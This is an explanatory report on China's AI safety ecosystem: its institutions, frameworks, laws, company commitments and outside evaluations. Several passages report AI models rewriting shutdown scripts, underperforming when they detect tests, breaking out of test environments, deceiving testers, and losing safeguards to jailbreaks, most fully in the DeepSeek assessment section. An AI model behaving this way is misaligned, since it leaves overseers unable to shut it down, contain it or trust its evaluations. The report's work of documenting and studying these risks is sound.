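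Concordia AI advises companies and policymakers, holds conferences and runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. Brian Tse is its chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng oversees its international work. Ng helped write the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that the British government commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Rismani, McGlynn and colleagues (2026) list Ng in the writing group for the 2026 edition.

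Concordia AI gets some of its income from the companies whose models it examines. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the tests for Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia says that it designed and ran the tests itself, that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. These are good terms, and some of the published findings are unflattering to DeepSeek. But Concordia, like auditors everywhere, has a reason to be tactful if it hopes for more commissions.

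Concordia has unusually good access in both China and the United States. Speakers and guests at its forum during the Shanghai conference in July 2026 included Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Chinese state television covered the forum as a serious occasion. Wang and Gao (2026), in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, report that more than 20 experts and policymakers attended and that the forum released five pieces of work, including tools, grading rules and emergency plans. In October a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI in San Francisco. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, citing Politico, reports that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did.

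These roles matter when foreign readers use Concordia's figures, because it counts the output of a field that it also advises, promotes and brings together. It therefore has reason to want the field to look healthy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, its partner on the 2025 risk framework, is also the most prolific group in Concordia's count. However, Concordia published its full list of papers and its method for the 2024 edition, so readers can check those numbers. The larger risk is probably that Concordia says less about censorship or the security services than a foreign observer would.

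### How CnAISDA came about

The best account of CnAISDA's origins is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that draws on dozens of interviews. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and several well-connected Chinese experts then wanted one for China.

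In June 2024, the American-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Chinese speakers responded enthusiastically. The following month, the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, but it did not say which risks the system should cover or whether the system would include a new institute.

Several groups then competed for the role. Institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but no official announcement followed for months.

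Other countries' AI safety institutes formed an international network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) concludes that China could not join important technical discussions at least partly because it lacked such an institute. China's counterpart, CnAISDA, debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit.

The name on Zeng's slide is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络. The last two characters mean "network", which describes the organisation better than "association", the word used in the English name. All the rival institutions could belong, so the government did not have to choose among them. The English name also reverses the Chinese order by putting safety before development. Each order suits its audience, though little should be inferred from this.

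The network's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a body under the industry ministry that, unlike the others, had little previous involvement in AI safety. It coordinates more than 20 industry organisations, including the semiconductor association, and has a branch that serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent development interests among so many safety specialists.

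Tsinghua University is the centre of the network. CnAISDA uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and many of its leading figures, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, are at the university. Fu Ying has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although its website did not list her in mid-2025. Tsinghua was an obvious host because it trains much of China's technical elite, has close links with officials and has worked with foreign universities since its founding.

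### What CnAISDA does, and what it lacks

CnAISDA's known work consists mainly of meetings and statements. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At the same conference, a group of Chinese companies repeated their voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA's name.

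A year later it organised a closed-door evening discussion in Shanghai on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure (Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026). The discussion covered evaluation, standards and cooperation. One co-host, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, studies how China presents itself abroad and is not a technical laboratory.

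The network's members test models separately. CAICT has the most regular programme. In July 2025 it tested 15 models from three companies and found serious risks, though ChinAI notes that most of its published results do not name the models. In February 2026 it expanded its tests to cover frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. Anonymous results may encourage companies to take part, but customers and foreign governments cannot use them to tell which models are dangerous.

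The British government created its institute as a new public body, which tests models with their developers' cooperation and does its own research. CnAISDA, by contrast, had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese in October 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Because the network is formally outside the government, it also has no evident authority to make a company hand over a model. A member such as CAICT can ask companies to take part in its tests, but the access they give is to CAICT rather than to the network.

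### A real institute or a diplomatic front

Some evidence suggests that CnAISDA could grow into a real safety institute. Its founders include people who had warned about catastrophic AI risks for years, which could have hurt their careers if the government had disapproved. It stayed focused on those risks in early 2025, when France and India launched institutes without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. Its loose structure is weak evidence either way, because Canada and France also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

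CnAISDA's members are also gaining influence and skill. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed government backing for the network. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Bowen, one of CnAISDA's leaders, suggested at the first meeting of TC260's AI safety working group in March 2026 that countries find ways to recognise each other's evaluation results. Developing such methods would be a practical first task for a Chinese institute with foreign partners.

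The opposing case is that CnAISDA was designed for a foreign audience. It launched in Paris, with a website only in English. The Party had called for a system to supervise AI safety at home, but CnAISDA mainly gives China a voice abroad. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it largely to take part in global discussions. A network that holds conferences also doesn't risk embarrassing Chinese companies, as an institute that tested their models and published the results could.

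Events since then mostly support this more sceptical view. When the authorities wanted a new safety test for AI models in 2026, they began a separate state-led project. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations among the project's concerns. These are much closer to the regulators' daily work than to the catastrophic risks in CnAISDA's founding document. CnAISDA's event that month was a private discussion.

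CnAISDA is more accurately described as a diplomatic office for existing institutions than as a "front", which implies that there is nothing behind it. Two of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, do real testing, and both would probably continue if CnAISDA disappeared. If China develops something like the British institute, it may well grow out of one of those members or a ministry, and CnAISDA would then either become its foreign department or fade away.

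An invitation from CnAISDA is useful to foreign scientists mainly for the people they can meet. Anyone who wants to compare test methods or repeat an experiment will need to work with a member directly, and American organisations face an extra obstacle in doing so. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars Americans from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers points out that the limits are unclear when the subject is AI, so a cautious American laboratory may decline to talk.

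## How the state turns concern about AI risk into rules

As of early December 2026, China had no binding rule written specifically to prevent loss of control over AI. Xi Jinping had spoken about the risk, TC260 had included it in three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and regulators had mentioned it in guidelines for AI agents. China's binding rules deal mainly with services offered to the public. They cover model outputs, the labeling of AI-generated content, data handling and, since July 2026, how AI companion services treat users who may grow attached to the companions.

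### From a speech to a penalty

Ng's *AI Policy in China* arranges the country's AI policy in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. The next month the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, according to AI Safety in China. The misuses he mentioned were leaks of personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations. Loss of control entered at the voluntary end in September, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), almost two years before Xi used the phrase about AI.

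Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai listed measures ranging from laws to emergency response. Two months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeated the list almost word for word in its principles. The 2025 version already had a principle on preventing loss of control, so Xi mostly added political weight to an idea that technical experts had supplied.

The closest thing to a rule came in May 2026, when the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. That phrase could cover both an agent that deletes a company's files and one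 that resists being shut down. Geopolitechs describes the guidelines as a policy framework and notes their emphasis on Chinese chips and operating systems, so they are also partly an industrial plan.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content show how quickly a proposal can become enforceable. TC260 called for labelling rules in its 2024 framework, and a mandatory national standard took effect a year later, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. In 2026 the CAC penalised apps, including Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the rules (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

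| Step | Labels on AI-generated content | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework | September 2024 | September 2024, expanded in 2025 and 2026 |
| Technical standard | Mandatory since 1 September 2025 | Related standards on agents and risk grading in preparation |
| Binding rule | Labelling measures, which the standard implements | None; guidelines for agents since May 2026 |
| Enforcement | Penalties in 2026 | Nothing yet to enforce |

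Loss of control is therefore at a stage between the framework and a technical standard. Rules on it will probably develop more slowly than the labelling rules did, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would resist being shut down, whereas an inspector can see whether a video carries a label. Labels also help the Party control information, and the labelling rules could build on a 2023 watermarking standard.

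### Three versions of the framework

TC260 publishes a new version of the framework every September under the CAC's guidance. The CAC has not hurried to issue more binding rules since it regulated generative AI in 2023, and in Geopolitechs' view, the CAC keeps its influence through these yearly updates. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. The drafters came from companies, research institutes and specialist bodies, including the CAC's own centre for data and technical support, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

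The 2024 version listed loss of control last, in its final group of risks, "ethical risks". TC260 gave it one sentence, about a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The 2025 version added a scenario in which a sudden leap in AI's intelligence comes before the loss of control. It also added an appendix on trustworthy AI, in which, Sheehan and Singer note, human control comes first. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the new material on extreme risks one of the most important changes.

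In 2026 TC260 began to describe some AI risks as having already occurred. Its list of flaws in current models includes taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers and hiding abilities. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, performed badly on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The box names no company, but the last case closely resembles the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face two months earlier.

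The preface of version 3.0 also mentions AI that improves itself at an accelerating pace and calls for vigilance about whether people can still predict and control where the technology is going. TC260 wants work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks, but in the same paragraph it calls the innovative development of AI the first priority.

**Biological misuse.** In 2024, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it told developers to keep sensitive data on those subjects out of training. In 2025 it added that terrorists might get the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Filtering the training data would not stop that.

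Other official documents cover the subject unevenly. AI Safety in China found that a government white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, but no other way AI could help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. In September 2026, a few days before version 3.0 came out, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI with biology.

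**Open-weight models.** The 2024 version contained only the general point that a model's security flaws pass to models built on it. Sheehan and Singer describe how the 2025 version dealt with open models directly, but they found its remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to better assessment of how flaws spread. In 2026 TC260 named two problems that are harder to solve. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. TC260 also complained that outsiders can hardly audit the safety rules of closed models. That complaint is reasonable, and it also suits China, whose companies compete by releasing open models.

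Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that some analysts expected the government to go further in the summer of 2026, because Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and other open models were catching up with the best in the world. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI. It would sort models into three tiers by capability and by how widely they could spread. The two scholars did not think that open models needed regulation urgently, but warned that a jump in capability could change that quickly.

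### Grading a system

Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system's level depends on where and how widely people use it and how intelligent it is, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

Suppose that a power company in one province installs an AI agent to balance supply and demand on its grid.

- **Application:** electricity is critical infrastructure, and a mistake could cut off hospitals, which pushes the grade up.
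- **Intelligence:** the agent plans several steps ahead and operates switches, but an engineer must approve each large change. This points to the middle of the scale.
- **Scale:** millions of people depend on the grid, though all in one province.

"Major" would be a sensible grade. If the same agent only drafted maintenance reports, the grade might fall to "low". If the company connected it to the national grid and removed the engineer, it would be hard to justify a lower grade than "extremely serious".

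The criteria come without a formula, so two careful graders could still disagree. Sheehan and Singer call the system high-level and somewhat bureaucratic, and TC260 expects each industry's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grades into a formal national standard.

The method also suits finished products better than research. A laboratory's most advanced model may have no users or application yet, so it would score low on two of the three criteria. A model could escape its developers' control before anyone outside the company had used it, but only the intelligence criterion would reflect that danger.

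### The AI safety working group

TC260 announced a working group for AI safety standards, known as WG9, on 20 March 2026. Until then a group on emerging technologies had handled the subject along with others, such as quantum computing. AI Safety in China names the four vice-chairs who serve under Zhou Bowen:

- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT
- Wei Kai, from CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao, from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
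- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

A scientist who runs a frontier laboratory leads the group, and most of his deputies come from bodies that deal with hackers, crime and insecure software. This mix could help the group deal with loss of control, since an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment does much of what a hacker does. It could also lead the group to focus more on attacks by people than on models that misbehave without an attacker.

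At the first meeting, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks, but most of the priorities TC260 published in April concern more immediate issues. The priorities are the grading of AI applications, the maturity of companies' safety capabilities, AI companions, agents, guardrails (filters and other limits on what a model may do), and the protection of data and personal information. Agents and guardrails are the most directly relevant to loss of control. A 90-page TC260 report on agents identifies 11 security threats, most of them everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. Its remedies include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

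Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's meeting in Shanghai in May 2026, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards. The group also has to propose an overall plan for the standards China needs. TC260 published its first such plan in January 2025, four months after the first framework. A new plan would show whether the concerns in version 3.0 will become standards that engineers can test against.

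### What the law requires

The strictest control applies when a company launches a service. Under the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Companies use the national standard to prepare, but it does not cover loss of control.

These duties apply to the service the public uses. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and company experts, including the lead drafters of two unofficial AI laws, explained that the rules exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. They saw this as good for innovation but suggested more caution with frontier models, according to AI Safety in China. A company can therefore train a very powerful model and study it internally before any launch assessment applies. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test,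 a stage the Chinese launch rules would not have covered. TC260's 2024 framework proposed registering AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning power, which could have narrowed this gap. The 2023 measures contain no such threshold.

The Cybersecurity Law has included an AI clause, Article 20, since January 2026. In it, the state promises to support AI research, supply data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. The article is in a chapter on what the government will promote, and it gives developers no new duties. Its main use is as a legal basis for officials writing more specific rules.

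The 2026 measures on AI companions bind companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to public services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. They ban AI partners for minors, though AI Safety in China notes that the government still encourages companion services in principle. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links the measures to fears of emotional dependence and manipulation, particularly among children and older people. These harms are largely unrelated to political content or catastrophe.

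Legal 500 calls this way of making law "small-incision", meaning that regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology or use. The rules rest on older laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. *China AI Note* (Duan, 2026) lists these laws together with regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The courts fill some of the gaps. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, covering fault, platform liability and the burden of proof (MLex, *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open*, 2026). The risk of paying damages may make companies more careful, but a court normally acts only after someone has suffered harm.

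A general AI law could cover the stages that the narrow rules miss. The State Council said in 2023 that it would work toward one, as DigiChina noted, but China still had none by December 2026. Scholars have written their own drafts. One, from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require developers to monitor and assess catastrophic risks from loss of control and take technical measures against them. A second group, at the China University of Political Science and Law, wants safety standards for frontier AI and accountability for extreme risks. Some experts have worked with both groups, so their proposals may converge.

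In November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission announced plans for legislation and for safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports, gives no timetable for either. Standards for the development stage would matter more for loss of control than another rule about public services.

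### Who has to take the tests

CAICT's tests are voluntary. The first version of its safety benchmark covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in use. The February 2026 version adds self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, and includes tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance.

CAICT's testing has lagged behind its announcements, and the categories for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. The first results were for agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A company could pass the usual content test and still sell an agent with that weakness. In an earlier round, CAICT found that most of the coding models it examined lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

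Doing badly on CAICT's tests seems to have few consequences for a company, since CAICT seldom names the models and the tests are separate from the CAC's launch assessment. The company learns where its model is weak, which may be enough if it already wants to improve. The industry ministry's newer project, the state-led benchmark that Chen describes, was still being built in July 2026.

Officials admit that testing is incomplete. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's centre for data and technical support, as saying that China urgently needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. It also quotes Li Yangchun, of another institute that helped draft version 3.0, who described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies check the results,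 and regulators carry out spot checks. Spot checks would give the tests some force if regulators could act on bad results.

### A shortcut through emergency powers

The Chinese state might not need a new AI law to make companies publish safety policies. In these policies, a developer names the dangerous abilities it tests for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. California has required the largest AI developers to publish such policies since January 2026, and Mills puts the maximum penalty at about a million dollars.

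The argument for requiring safety policies starts from China's practice of making organisations prepare for disasters. Xi called in April 2025 for the country to apply emergency management to AI, and TC260 published a guide to AI emergencies that September. Under the guide, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators. Incidents fall into four levels of severity, the highest of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A safety policy would fit easily into this system because it provides early warning, through tests for dangerous abilities, and an emergency plan, through precautions agreed beforehand. Officials could present the requirement as an extension of existing duties, without waiting for the legislature.

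The guide covers illegal content, data breaches and cyberattacks but not loss of control, so officials would first have to decide that a model evading its developers counts as an emergency. Even then, emergency powers would be more likely to lead to a plan filed with a regulator than a public one. Filing alone would make companies prepare, but foreign governments would still not know what those companies had promised.

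### Strict on content, light on catastrophe

Critics say that China polices its models' output but does very little about catastrophic risk. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that Chinese models have the Party's information control built in and spread it abroad as other countries adopt them. China's binding rules largely support the wider criticism. They bar a chatbot from launching if it answers too many political questions wrongly, but none of them was written to address models that deceive their testers.

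China moves from voluntary guidance to binding rules in stages, and it can move fast. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much sooner than the United States would with similar guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, points out in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may follow version 3.0 of the framework even though it is not mandatory. Companies that expect this have a reason to comply early.

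The response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, shows how quickly the state can act. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February, CNCERT followed in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" a week later. TC260 soon produced a draft guide to installing, using and removing the software. But OpenClaw was already on people's computers, and its faults were ordinary security flaws that officials knew how to describe. They have much less to go on when the risk is loss of control and nothing has yet gone wrong.

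The critics are right about the rules in force in December 2026. The reply is plausible as a forecast, and the system built for censorship makes it more plausible. The CAC already has a register of models, a required test and the power to keep a service off the market, all of which most governments would have to create. It could add questions about deception and shutdown to the test. The test would still not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, unless the government also narrowed the exemption for research.

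## What Chinese AI companies do about safety, and what outside tests find

Chinese AI companies have promised to test their models for safety, but they publish few of the results. Outside testers find large differences between Chinese models, and they find that safeguards weaken sharply when a model runs without the developer's filters. In the second half of 2026, several companies began to restrict or delay the release of dangerous abilities. In December, DeepSeek set conditions for publishing the weights, or trained parameters, of its strongest models.

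### Promises and published results

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, which works with CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier risks.

No regulator enforces these promises. CAICT comes closest to checking them, and according to ChinAI, its partnership with the alliance helps persuade companies to take part in its tests. But most of the results are anonymous, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular company has kept its promises.

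SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, instead looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a result to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had a result by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information, but nothing specific enough to count.

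The review covers only what companies publish, and they may test much more in private. Chinese law requires a security assessment before many public services launch, so many of these models must have gone through some testing, though mostly on content. The total also includes models from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT made chatbot safety a public issue. It averages about 95 models per company, which suggests that many were minor variants of the same system. A count of flagship models from 2026 alone might look better.

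SemiAnalysis's figures show that a customer choosing a Chinese model on launch day could almost never read a safety result for it. This is a poor record, given that the industry's leading companies promised to be more open. SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese developers, so its figures cannot show whether foreign companies publish more.

### American assessments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) puts Chinese and foreign companies side by side. The institute is an American non-profit that organised the 2023 open letter for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Its July 2026 grades run from A+ down to F:

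| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba | D- | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies are in the lower part of the table, along with the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, and DeepSeek had each earned a D the previous winter. The Chinese companies' best grades are for current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta. This fits Chinese regulation's emphasis on what public services produce. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers commended Chinese companies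 for practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

The index favours companies that publish a lot. A developer that tests thoroughly but doesn't publish the results will get a low grade for information sharing and probably for risk assessment too. The institute also campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, so it grades every company strictly, and none earned more than a D+ for existential safety. DeepSeek got its F for safety frameworks before it had published one.

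Average grades for a country or company can hide big differences between models. In late 2025, Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, tested how well several models resisted jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that MiniMax's M2 and Anthropic's Claude resisted every attempt, DeepSeek's model resisted 87 percent, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted only 42 percent. Two of Alibaba's models scored 84 and 32 percent. All of these models are now old. Holistic AI also benefits when tests reveal problems, but that would not explain why the Chinese models' scores differ so much.

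Commercial interests make the dispute over Zhipu's GLM-5.3 harder to judge. In late September 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Anthropic sells closed models, which customers can use online but cannot download, so it gains if people distrust open ones. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models, has the opposite interest, because companies that run their own models need chips. American and Chinese companies are also in dispute over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

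Anthropic's argument could still be right, and outsiders are well placed to check it. Any laboratory with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, whereas the full weights of closed American models are not available to outsiders.

Some Americans want their government to do more of this testing. The policy paper *Red Lines* proposes a classified programme at the Department of Energy that would attack Chinese AI systems to find their weaknesses. It also proposes that the Department of Commerce publish reports twice a year. Classified tests might find things that public ones miss, but Chinese companies could not check the results or use them to fix their models. Testing only Chinese systems would also not show whether American ones had the same faults.

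### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI runs a Chinese alternative, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests foreign and Chinese models in the same way. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, it covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It tracks four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

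In each area, Concordia runs one set of tests for dangerous ability and another for safe behaviour, then combines the two scores into a risk index. If two models are equally good at finding flaws in software, the one that refuses fewer requests to attack a company's network gets the higher index. A weak model can have a low index even if it refuses almost nothing, because it could do little harm. The index can therefore rise because models become more capable, even if their safeguards stay the same.

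In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that in the first quarter of the year safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may account for part of the rise.

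The split that Concordia found in May makes sense given the pressures on companies. Customers, regulators and journalists notice when a chatbot explains how to hack a bank. Nobody complains about a model's tendency to resist shutdown until the model acts on it, so companies have less reason to spend money on addressing that tendency.

### The DeepSeek assessment

The most detailed public tests of a Chinese model are in Concordia's November 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment under terms that barred it from designing the tests or interpreting or approving the results. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor, two other Chinese models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran tests with and without the guardrails that DeepSeek adds in its own service.

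Concordia AI found the model's abilities less dangerous than those of the best open-weight and best closed models in every area it tested.

| Area | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help a user find and exploit software flaws; cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target alone |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some tests; could help with laboratory problems and with reading DNA and protein sequences |
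| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but the strongest models tested know more about hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Easier to catch manipulating people than its predecessor; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but less often than other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long; sometimes tries to prevent its own shutdown |

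Concordia found that in 40 percent of relevant cases, the model rewrote the script that would have turned it off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 percent. Even 12 percent would be unacceptable in a system that ran something important, such as the power grid.

The misuse tests also show that the model's safety depends heavily on filters. When Concordia attacked the model with jailbreaks that it adapted during testing, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding filters improved the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. A criminal who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters.

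The shutdown figure should be read with caution. Concordia could only send the model requests and read its responses, so it could not look inside the model for the cause of the behaviour. It also found that the model often identified the shutdown test as a test. This might have made the model behave better than usual, in which case the real rate would be higher. Or the model might have treated the test as fiction and rewritten the script because nothing seemed to be at stake, in which case the real rate would be lower.

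Other testers have found the same problem. A laboratory called Neo Research found that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. Any test of a frontier model now has this weakness, whichever country the model comes from.

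### New restrictions in 2026

In the second half of 2026, several Chinese companies changed how they release models. In September Concordia reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages rather than to everyone at once. In October it reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that Moonshot had limited the help its Kimi models give with cyberattacks.

Each measure has a limit. Staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but by late September anyone could download GLM-5.3, and Zhipu cannot take it back. Moonshot can refuse to help attackers who use its own service, but it cannot control copies of Kimi K3 on other people's computers. The value of ByteDance's new department will depend on whether it can delay a launch that the rest of the company wants.

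DeepSeek went further on 3 December, a week after Concordia published its assessment, by releasing a 12-page summary of a policy on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers. DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier for each kind of risk.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
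|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes, if it passes a safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Only after further analysis, precautions and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or beyond the frontier | Only with committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

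DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that before DeepSeek publishes a model, it must test that model without the service's filters. This is a sensible response to what Concordia found, since DeepSeek will be testing the model in the form that people will download.

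One weakness of the tiers is that they compare a model with its rivals. The reasoning seems to be that a model adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. But if a less careful company publishes a more powerful model, DeepSeek's next release could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming safer. The rule also gives dangerous tendencies less weight than dangerous abilities. V4 Pro 0813 would be L1 in every area on Concordia's results, so DeepSeek could publish it without asking the committee, despite the model's tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts. DeepSeek would have to rely on the L1 safety assessment to catch that tendency.

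DeepSeek will also check itself. The committee must have at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management, security, legal, policy, product and other teams. It may invite outside experts but does not have to. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a Chinese news report on the policy, Liu (2026) doubts that companies will strictly keep promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with profit.

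According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's policy borrows categories for its red lines from the second version of the risk framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Shared red lines make companies easier to compare. But Concordia helped write the standard, DeepSeek paid it to test a model, and it may one day have to say whether DeepSeek crossed a line.

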